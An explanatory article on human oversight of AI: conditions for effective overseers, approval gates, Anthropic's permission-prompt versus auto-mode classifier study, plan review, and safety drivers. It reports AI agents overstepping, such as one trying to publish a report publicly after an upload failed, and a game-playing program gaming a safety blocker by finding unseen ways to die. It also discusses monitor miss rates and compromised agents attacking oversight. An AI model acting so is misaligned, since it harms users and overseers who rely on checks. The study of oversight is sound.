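# Humans in the loop as a safety check on AI systems

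## What a human in the loop is, and what makes one a check

A human in the loop is a person who must approve an AI system's action before it takes effect, or whose judgments are used to train the system. Lawmakers, companies and safety researchers rely on such people to stop errors and harmful actions that the system's designers failed to prevent. But the phrase often means little more than that a person is present, and that person may be unable to stop anything.

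In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in computer science and psychology to check an AI system's marking of student answers to two exercises, with 41 answers to each. The researchers told the experts that university rules required a person to do this. The experts received a sample solution, the answers and the points the system had given, and they had 20 minutes for all 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this method ineffective and frustrating. An expert who approved all the marks when time ran out, checked or not, would still formally count as a human in the loop.

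*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, records the usual distinction, as drawn by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg at a 2025 gathering of oversight researchers. A person in the loop approves the system's output. A person on the loop watches the system act by itself and can step in. An overseer is a person in either role, whatever the job title. An approval gate is a point at which the system must stop until an overseer says yes or no. An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions, such as running commands, towards a goal. It may have a gate before every command, a gate only before commands that delete something, or no gate and a person nearby with a stop button.

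Whether someone counts as a human in the loop sometimes depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of an automated factory line with a quality inspector at the end. Management can describe this as a machine plus a separate check, or as one system with a human in the loop, but the inspector does the same work and misses the same faults either way.

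### What three fields wanted the person for

In aviation and process control (the running of power stations and factories, for example), engineers wanted a human who could take over in conditions that the automation could not handle. A crew may use an automatic flight guidance system only within set limits of altitude, speed and weather, and people monitor it throughout. This arrangement only works if the person taking over knows what is going on at the handover, but long periods of monitoring reduce both attention and skill.

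Critics of autonomous weapons wanted the human to do a different job, which was to exercise moral judgment and answer for the result. Once launched, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) lists three objections to them: machines cannot draw the distinctions that the laws of war require, such as that between a combatant and a civilian; leaving life and death to a machine is wrong in itself; and after a wrongful killing there may be nobody whom a court could fairly hold responsible. A common response was to require an operator somewhere "in the kill chain". According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, critics found this far too loose, because the operator has little time, sees only part of the situation and tends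 to accept what the machine proposes. They asked for "meaningful human control" instead, but disagreed about what it required. Some held that proper planning under existing NATO targeting procedures was enough, while others insisted on a human decision close in time to each attack.

Machine-learning researchers mostly wanted human judgments as training data. Human judgment is slow and expensive, so their main concern has been how to get the most from a limited amount of it. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues named this problem scalable oversight, meaning how to use limited human oversight effectively to align the training of AI models. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues posed a harder version, how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills the task needs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios, but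 no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. It also reports no known literature on how people could keep up with large volumes of AI output such as code and experiments.

A person can easily serve one of these purposes without serving the others. An operator may be there to take the blame for a strike but have no practical way to prevent it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, regard this as the most serious failure of oversight, in which people are responsible for harm they cannot prevent while everyone else believes that a human has control. A rater can do the training job well and not be watching when the finished model does something dangerous.

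### Four conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They consider an overseer effective if and only if he or she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much a person needs depends on the setting. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing software that ranks university applicants may only need to be free to disregard the ranking. A worker whose stop button does not work lacks causal power, and so does a reviewer whose objections the organisation ignores by default. Both have what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options. An unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line, is still a real one, though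 its drawbacks will affect whether anyone takes it.

A person has epistemic access when they know enough, though not necessarily everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are possible and what each would lead to. A doctor with little experience of a disease may lack epistemic access to an AI diagnosis of it, because they would struggle to tell a wrong diagnosis from a right one. The problem is worse with code. Manheim and Homewood point out that when a language model changes code in a complex system, even the active developers very often do not understand the impact of the changes. Tests can catch some faults, but in Manheim and Homewood's view, a person who watches the edits being made is not providing meaningful oversight.

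Self-control means that overseers can choose any of the actions open to them and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues imagine somebody monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. That person may have a working stop button and know when to press it, but will still miss the moment. Severe lack of sleep has the same effect. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) adds threats as another cause, since an overseer under duress carries out somebody else's decisions.

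The remaining condition is fitting intentions. A racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly plainly lacks them. Milder cases are probably far more common. A personnel manager whose task is to invite only the strongest candidates has a conflict of interest if they must also correct unfair rankings, since a correction may mean inviting people who look weaker on paper. Overseers may also let a bad output stand if they must file a report each time they override the system and expect to have no good explanation.

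Automation bias, which affects these conditions, is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself, even when other evidence shows that the suggestion is wrong. It grows with the machine's reliability. When a system is nearly always right, it is rational for overseers to turn their attention to other work, and because nothing bad happens for a long while, they learn to see checking as a waste of time. Psychologists call the result "learned carelessness". Overseers first lose epistemic access and can end up rubber-stamping, which means approving the machine's answers without examining them. One partial remedy is to have overseers form their own view of a case before they see the machine's answer, though people like such systems less.

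On a standard philosophical view, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. Sterz and colleagues therefore summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If they are right, an overseer without the means to act is not responsible, so an organisation cannot justifiably keep that person in place to take the blame. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that overseers feel this themselves. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than those with a meaningful choice. The experiment does not show how many crashes a better-placed person would prevent.

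As a definition, the four conditions are close to a truism, since somebody who can avert a harm, knows how, is in a state to act and wants to will usually avert it. Their value is in diagnosis, because an investigator can split "there was a human in the loop" into four claims and check each one. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and they acknowledge that how much of each condition is enough for a given setting is still open.

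### Judging the result, and judging the system

Lauber-Rönsberg spoke at a week-long seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science research meetings. The seminar produced a working definition of human oversight, which Gaube and colleagues give in full. Under this definition, oversight is a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It is often spread over several people and an organisation. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicate that they should. Oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

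That last clause shifts the standard from the person to the outcome, which includes any harm an overseer does by overriding a correct output. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition for oversight. At the lowest, the human takes over when the system fails. At the next, the human detects the system's errors. At the highest, the human relies on the system exactly when it is right, so that the two together do better than either alone. The definition fits people who watch or approve a running system, but it fits raters badly because they work before the system is in use. The four conditions still apply to raters with little change. A rater must be able to tell a good answer from a bad one, and the rating must make a difference to the trained model.

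Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control covers the system as well as the person. It has two necessary conditions, adapted from a philosophical theory of free will and responsibility. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. *Tracing* requires that one can always trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation who has a proper moral understanding of it. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, illustrates tracking with a passenger in a self-driving car who wants to be home in time for a football match. A car that took sharp turns at high speed to save time would serve that plan but fail to track the passenger's reasons, which include arriving safely. Tracing requires somebody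 who understands what the car can do and appreciates their own responsibility for it. Naming a responsible person after the fact does not satisfy this condition if that person had neither the training nor the technical means to act.

Neither condition requires anybody to approve each action. A machine that reliably responds to the right reasons, built by people who understand it, could be under meaningful human control without such approval. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on provides no such control, even if the procedure requires it. It is hard to show that a system tracks reasons at all. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want this responsiveness to be demonstrable and verifiable, but nobody yet knows how to do that in general for a large machine-learning system, which is one reason people still require human approval. Kozlovski raises a separate problem,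 which is that the reasons, once weighed, may not favour any single action, even if the system has identified all of them.

### Oversight as a chain

An overseer stops a harmful action only if four things happen in order: the action reaches the overseer, the overseer notices that something is wrong with it, the overseer refuses it, and the refusal takes effect in the system that would do the damage before the damage is done. Epistemic access and self-control mainly affect noticing, fitting intentions affect refusing, and causal power affects what a refusal achieves. Whoever designed the gate largely determines whether the action reaches anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues similarly that approval becomes largely formal unless overseers have evidence they can use, enough time to weigh it, the authority to step in and some way to alter what happens.

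The catch rate, the share of harmful actions that the overseer stops, is then a product:

catch rate = P(reaches the person) × P(noticed, if it reaches) × P(refused, if noticed) × P(refusal takes effect, if refused)

Suppose, for illustration, that the four probabilities are 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, where 0.5 is the probability of noticing. Their product is about 0.36, so about 64 of every hundred harmful actions go through, even though three of the four probabilities are high. The product can't exceed its smallest factor. Raising the three high probabilities to 1 would therefore increase the catch rate only to 0.5, whereas raising the probability of noticing alone from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase it to about 0.66.

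The links also affect one another. A designer who sends more actions to the overseer raises the first figure, the share that reaches the person, but leaves less attention for each action. If that share rose from 0.9 to 1 while noticing fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the extra gates would lower the catch rate to about 0.32.

Whether adding a second reviewer helps depends on why the first one missed things. If two reviewers each notice half of the harmful actions and their lapses are independent, together they will notice three quarters, which raises the catch rate to about 0.55. If both miss the same half because neither understands that kind of failure, the second adds nothing. Manheim and Homewood make this point about review in general, arguing that more review helps with human fallibility but not with a lack of understanding.

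A catch rate means little without the number of harmless actions the overseer also refused, since an overseer who refused everything would score very well and make the system useless. An average catch rate for accidental errors is also a poor guide to deliberate ones, because an attacker will target the weakest part of the oversight. Ditz and colleagues treat oversight as an attack surface, with the overseer, the monitoring software and the connections between them all open to tampering, and they count a compromised AI agent among the possible attackers.

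### Needed and impractical

Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, argued that a human in the loop is both necessary and unworkable. Human involvement is necessary because machine-learning systems fail in ways they do not detect themselves. They are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to fool them, and they do not detect changes in context. Human involvement is unworkable because computers are orders of magnitude faster than people, often much cheaper, and better at using large datasets. Those advantages are a large part of why people use these systems. There is little reason to prefer a system slowed to human speed over simple automation of choices made in advance, but a human cannot follow a system running at full speed. Manheim cites Richard Danzig, a writer on military technology, who compared human decision-makers to riders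 on powerful beasts that they can hardly assess, crossing ground they cannot see.

Manheim suggested that people oversee the limits within which a system decides, rather than each decision. Engineers can sometimes prove that such limits are safe, as with a rule that keeps a self-driving car far enough from the car ahead to stop in time. Other limits are crude, such as the circuit breakers that cap price movements on financial markets. Manheim's proposal, a "dynamic safety envelope", falls between the two. Automated tools and people adjust it as conditions change, at a speed people can manage. In his example, software that bans propaganda accounts stops itself or sets the new data aside when the accounts' behaviour shifts suddenly, and a person then investigates without time pressure. He knew of no such system and presented the idea as a stopgap.

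The argument is strongest for systems that make many fast decisions of roughly equal weight, and weaker where few steps are consequential. An agent that works for an hour and then asks before deleting a database loses very little by waiting for an answer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends a similar approach, restricting what can happen without further authorisation and directing human attention to the decisions with the greatest potential impact. Such restrictions still require somebody to know which actions are consequential, and a harmful action wrongly classed as minor never reaches a person.

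By 2025 Manheim's position had shifted a little. He and Homewood allow that a human in the loop can provide effective control, given intentional design and a substantive argument that the system as built achieves it. They put the burden of proof on whoever makes that claim. In their view, stating that there is a human in the loop demonstrates nothing, and a developer should say which risks the person addresses, under what conditions the method works and how it can fail. In a post about the paper, *No, We're Not Getting Meaningful Oversight of AI* (2025), Manheim said more bluntly that hardly anyone, for almost any application of AI, oversees it sufficiently by the paper's standard. He offers no survey to support this judgment, but the demand for documentation is reasonable whether or not he is right.

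The overseers in the cases that follow hold very different positions. Programmers approve the commands of coding agents, often one at a time. A safety driver is on the loop of a self-driving test car, and officials review what an algorithm has decided about other people. Raters judge a model's outputs during training. Two of the cases are largely theoretical. In one, a person can switch a machine off, and the question is when the machine has reason to let that happen. In the other, a system tries to anticipate an overseer's approval when choosing what to do. The last group, staff and outside evaluators working inside AI companies, inspects how a system is developed as well as what it does.

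## People who approve each action of an AI agent

The strictest way to keep a human in the loop is to require a person's approval for every action a system takes. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this on programs learning to play Atari video games, to see whether a program could learn a task without causing a single catastrophe.

The programs used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually learns to favour the actions that bring more of it. Such a program usually has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it, which is unacceptable if the mistake is hitting a pedestrian. Saunders and colleagues therefore placed a human overseer between the program and the game. They defined a catastrophic action as one that the overseer would not accept under any circumstances, even at the start of training,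 and they let the overseer decide which actions those were.

For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a game slowed down enough to follow. Whenever the program playing it proposed a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the program received a penalty. The researchers recorded each situation, the proposed action and whether the person had blocked it. They then paused the game and used these records to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to imitate the person's decisions. They tuned this "Blocker" to risk blocking harmless actions rather than let catastrophic ones through. The Blocker then replaced the person, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

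Losing at Atari harms nobody, so the researchers chose events to treat as catastrophes: moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Programs without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. When a person and then the Blocker oversaw them, the Pong and Space Invaders programs caused none and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths continued but fell from one per 200 frames to one per 10,000.

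An earlier Road Runner Blocker appeared to work at first but later failed. The program had learned that dying at the right moment let it repeat part of the first level, where points were easier to earn than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare for a long time. After 16 million frames, the program found another way to die, in a part of the screen that looked unlike most of the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost as high as it had been without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

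Saunders and colleagues also tested whether penalties alone would prevent catastrophes. A program that received large penalties for catastrophes, but whose actions nobody blocked, learned to avoid most of them but never stopped causing them entirely. In Pong, they traced this to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a program that has avoided an action for a long time loses what it had learned about the action and tries it again. Human or automated blocking therefore had to stay in place permanently, even after a program seemed to have learned to avoid catastrophes.

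The conditions made the task easy for the overseers, who were two of the paper's authors. They could block any action, and the game paused until they decided. A player could still avoid each catastrophe at the last moment, so the overseers only had to recognise an imminent accident and needed no skill at the game. Deleting a database is a similar case, because refusing the final command is enough to prevent it. A poor design decision that ruins a software project a month later is a different case, because there is no single moment that an overseer would recognise as the accident.

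### The price in human time

*Trial without Error* gives a formula for how long the person must stay. Training the Blocker takes a certain number of catastrophic examples, and the person has to sit through all the harmless actions in between:

C = t × ρ × N

Here C is the total human time, t is the time per decision, ρ is the number of actions per catastrophic action, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs. In Pong, a decision took 0.8 seconds, one action in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 examples were enough, so the total human time was a little over four hours. After the program had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with a program that careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days.

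Decisions about real work take longer than decisions about Pong. Suppose a person takes 10 seconds to review each action, one action in 100,000 is catastrophic, and the classifier needs 1,000 examples of catastrophic actions. The person would have to review about 100 million actions, which would take a billion seconds. That is about 32 years of continuous review, or roughly 145 years of full-time work at 1,920 hours a year.

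The formula implies that a safer system takes more of a person's time to oversee, because the person waits longer for each informative example. It is also optimistic, since it assumes that the person recognises every catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues suggested calling the person only when the program was near danger or in an unfamiliar situation. They added that the mechanism that decides when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, which is nearly as hard as the original problem.

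Robotics researchers have since looked for ways to reduce the work. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), most systems that let people intervene in a robot's training still rely on the operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. The paper's system gives those jobs to a second program that learns alongside the robot, and a person can still take over as a backstop.

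### The permission prompt

A coding agent is a language model connected to a programmer's computer, where it reads files, writes code and runs commands to complete a task the programmer has described. Claude Code is the coding agent sold by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In manual mode, it can read files freely but needs the user's approval before it changes anything or runs a command, apart from a few commands known to be safe. A prompt shows the proposed action, and the agent waits until the user approves or refuses. Users can also turn off these prompts for a particular kind of command.

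A user who approves each action can block a harmful one before it does any damage. This check fails if the action never reaches the user or if the user doesn't notice that something is wrong with it. Many users let some actions skip approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of active command-line users had written rules to let some commands run without asking, and that many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

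Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accept 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so an attentive user would approve most of them too, and the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Measuring how well people review commands requires showing them one that is known to be dangerous.

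Anthropic wanted to compare human review with auto mode, an alternative it first released in March 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how auto mode handles each action. File reads and searches go ahead without a check, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo later. Most other actions, including shell commands and anything that touches outside services, go to a classifier built on a language model. The classifier first makes a quick pass that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower one that reasons about whatever was flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so it judges an action by what it does. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode returns to manual approval.

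### One dangerous command among many

For the comparison, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

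The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Psychologists find a similar decline in people who monitor reliable machines for long periods. Late in a session, the testers refused plainly dangerous commands about as rarely as Claude Code's ordinary users refuse commands of any kind (3%).

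Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got past auto mode. A person could also review whatever the classifier allows, but Anthropic reports that the testers refused only 6 commands that auto mode allowed, while auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
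| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding the person raises the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943, and the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. To get this gain, the person has to read every prompt the classifier lets through.

A person contributes even less than the 13.6% suggests. Of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, people refused 137, or 15%. Of the 116 it allowed, they refused 6, or 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. If each tester's decision is independent, a gap this wide would arise by chance less than once in a hundred studies of this size. People did worse on the commands that the classifier missed, probably because commands that look innocent tend to be harder for both to catch.

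It also matters whether the classifier or the person makes the final decision. Suppose the classifier only raised an alert, which a person could override. If that person behaved like the testers, only the 137 commands that both stopped would remain blocked, and the catch rate would drop from 89% to 13%. The real result should be better, since a warning would presumably make people look harder. But Anthropic's study didn't test this, and a tired user would have a reason to override a block that was holding up their work.

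The figures also affect the plan in *Trial without Error*, which uses human decisions to train a classifier that then replaces the human. An overseer who recognises 13.6% of catastrophes would need more than 230 years, instead of 32, to label 1,000 of them correctly. In that time, the overseer would also label more than 6,000 other catastrophes as safe in the training data.

### How far the study can carry

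Anthropic commissioned the study, published it and used it to justify changing its own product's default setting that August. In October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps. The vendor collected the data. The design is sensible, with one known danger per person and no hint about what the researchers were measuring, but no outside group has yet reported repeating the comparison.

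The testers were also working on somebody else's code in an environment where nothing they valued could break. Programmers working on their own unpublished code have more reason to read carefully, and they know more about what should be there. That knowledge may matter more. When Anthropic examined the classifier's mistakes in March, it found that in most of them the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a request to clean up a set of proposed changes doesn't obviously authorise overwriting the project's history. Users know best what they meant, but testers in an artificial project had no such intentions, so the 5% is a poor guide to how often real users would catch this kind of error. However, real users approve 97% of prompts, so they are unlikely to be checking each one closely against what they meant.

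Judging either catch rate also requires a false-alarm rate, but the August report gives none from the experiment for the people or the classifier. The closest available figure is from the March evaluation, in which auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. Ordinary users refuse about 3% of prompts, but nobody has reported how many of those refusals were justified.

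The same March evaluation tested the classifier on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping in an employee's session. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation, used deliberately ambiguous requests and found a miss rate of 81% across 253 actions, according to OwnYourAI's summary, largely because some actions never reached the classifier. These tests used different actions and in some cases different versions of the software, so a user can't take 89% as the share of harm that auto mode will prevent in their own work.

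Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. The comparison supports the experiment, but less strongly than it first appears to, because users chose their own mode and those with riskier work may have preferred manual approval. Also, a language model graded the sessions, and the sample excludes everything the safety systems failed to flag.

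### Why people refuse plans

Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts but 39% of plans. In plan mode, according to a user guide by joeyyu23, the agent can read and analyse files but can't change them or run commands. It then sets out what it intends to do, and the user can ask questions and request changes before letting it start. The same people are using the same product in both cases, so a general indifference to oversight can't explain the gap.

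Frequency probably explains part of the difference. According to Anthropic, developers who use permission prompts have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. A plan usually needs approval only once, at the start of a task. A plan also describes the work in terms the user already cares about, such as which feature to build and which files to change. A shell command can be one line of abbreviations whose effect depends on the state of the machine, so a user who doesn't know that state can't tell what the command will do, however carefully they read it.

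The incentives also favour approving a command when prompted but revising a plan. Refusing a command interrupts a job that is under way, and the user may then have to work out an alternative. Sending back a plan takes a few minutes and is an ordinary part of working out what one wants.

The 39% figure doesn't measure how often people catch dangerous plans. Many of those users presumably had reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different design or remembering something they had forgotten to mention. Agents may also write bad plans more often than they issue bad commands. A fair test would insert a clearly dangerous step into a plan and count how many people object, as the 2026 study did with commands. Until someone runs that test, the refusal rates are good evidence that people engage with plans but weak evidence that they would stop a dangerous one.

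A plan also can't list what the agent will do when something goes wrong. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent tried to upload a report to an internal drive, the upload failed, and the agent then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The original plan might have said "upload the report", which a sensible reviewer would have approved. Auto mode stopped the second attempt. Plan review is suited to catching mistakes in what the agent is trying to do, but another check is needed to catch actions it improvises along the way.

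### From approving to interrupting

People seem to approve individual actions less often as they gain experience with coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

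Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. Beginners approve each step and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. With experience, users move from being in the loop to being on the loop. The company concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, since this would add friction without necessarily adding safety. In its view, people need to be in a position to monitor the agent and intervene.

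The data are consistent with that account but don't establish it. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Manual approval was also still the default setting at the time, so some of the change may be people learning where the settings were. The most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%) and because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Users also interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. An interruption therefore doesn't usually mean that someone prevented harm. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of steps uninterrupted. Without knowing how many of those steps should have been interrupted, nobody can calculate from the 9% interruption rate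 what share of problems users catch.

Agents also become harder to watch as their work gets longer. A typical turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. On the API, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. They were less often involved in the work that was hardest to check, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are so many.

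Sometimes the agent itself stops to ask the user a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions let a person make a decision when their input is useful. But the agent asks only when it registers doubt, so it won't check a wrong guess that it is confident about. Anthropic's log of past incidents includes cases where agents acted on mistaken guesses about what the user wanted.

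### Errors that no prompt reveals

Some serious mistakes involve no dangerous command. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on routine research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory's method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly's data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the researchers at first counted the run as a success. They found the error only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its result.

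A permission prompt would have been little help. Reading a data file and calculating an average are harmless, so a reviewer looking for danger would rightly have approved each step. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have had to read the code as a biologist would and check whether the calculation still accounted for the differences between individual flies.

Another laboratory example is subtler. The programming language Python starts counting at zero, while MATLAB starts at one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for the difference will shift every label by one frame of video. The code runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible, but each label describes the wrong moment of the fly's movement.

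One of the laboratory's researchers, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, had found an easier way to check some of this work. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a plot of the two front legs should show one trace rising as the other falls. If it doesn't, something went wrong earlier in the analysis. The check takes seconds because it uses what Ryo knows about flies and doesn't require him to follow every step the agent took. It wouldn't reveal the one-frame shift, since the traces would still alternate.

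People often can't follow every step an agent takes. Passi and Singh cite a test that asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. The answer required only two city names, but the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

Passi and Singh conclude that overseers must know the system well enough, see enough of what it does, have meaningful control over it, and be able to intervene in time. Knowledge and observation roughly make up epistemic access, and control and intervention make up causal power. In the products they observed, companies had concentrated on intervention, because a confirmation button is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. They argue that the overseer then takes the blame for failures caused by other people's design choices.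 They want builders to add "deliberate points of friction" where people can inspect and redirect the work, and employers to give reviewers the time and authority to do so.

The fieldwork covers too few cases to show how common such errors are. It does show a limit of Anthropic's experiment, which measured whether people notice a command that is recognizably dangerous on its own. Approving actions one at a time is much worse at catching errors that depend on how several actions fit together, and a classifier that judges dangerous commands has the same weakness.

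### Keeping the gate for what cannot be undone

Some companies have started to argue against approval loops altogether. Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, said that people repeatedly asked to approve agents' actions at first "do a good job", then an okay job, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he compared them with hospital staff who respond to every alarm on their first day but miss a real emergency after weeks of false alarms. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study fits his description.

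Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, logs record that it acted on behalf of a named employee, and whoever deployed it answers for any outage it causes. Amazon combines this with fixed rules against destructive actions and limits on what each agent may do. The rules can prevent harm. Accountability works more indirectly, by giving people a reason to deploy agents carefully, and it can't restore a deleted database. If the named employee could not realistically have foreseen the failure, accountability may also put them in the position that Passi and Singh object to.

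Amazon also still uses human review. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes a failure in which the company lost orders and revenue, and which involved advice an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon responded by requiring additional reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes. This is compatible with Brandwine's complaint, because a senior engineer who examines one finished change and has the authority to reject it is doing a different job from someone who clicks through a hundred prompts.

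The best argument for keeping some approval gates is that very few actions are irreversible. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken through its API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Reviewing 100,000 actions for 10 seconds each would take 278 hours. Reviewing only the 800 irreversible ones for a full minute each would take about 13 hours, and the reviewer would see one prompt for every 125 actions. If attention declines with the number of prompts, as the study suggests, this should also improve the catch rate.

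Even an inattentive reviewer can be worth having when the stakes are high enough. Suppose such a reviewer stops 13.6% of harmful actions and each review costs $2 of their time. A routine command with a one in 100,000 chance of causing $1,000 of damage has an expected cost of one cent, so reviewing it saves about a tenth of a cent on average, far less than the review costs. An irreversible change with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100,000 of damage has an expected cost of $100, so reviewing it saves an average of $13.60, well above the $2 spent.

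Anthropic partly follows this logic in Claude Code. Its documentation lists actions that no mode approves automatically, though users who have turned off the other prompts can also turn off the prompt for one of these actions. In auto mode, the classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command personally, which takes more thought than pressing "approve". Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

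That advice depends on someone sorting the actions correctly. The 0.8% comes from a language model that judged actions one at a time, so it can't show how several reversible steps add up to something permanent. It also describes a period when nearly half of the activity was software engineering, where people can test and undo much of their work. The share could be much higher in finance or medicine. The advice also assumes that people review rare, important actions more carefully than the testers reviewed routine ones. This is plausible, given how people treat plans, but nobody has measured it. A company that relies on such approvals could find out by occasionally changing the text of a prompt, as Anthropic's vendor did, and counting how many of its reviewers refuse.

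## The safety driver in a self-driving test car

A car in traffic can't wait for a person's answer the way a coding agent can, so companies testing self-driving cars have often put a safety driver on the loop, behind the wheel and ready to take over if something goes wrong. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car with safety driver Rafaela Vasquez on board struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Vasquez was unhurt.

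The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software, was travelling at about 44 mph. Herzberg was crossing a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk.

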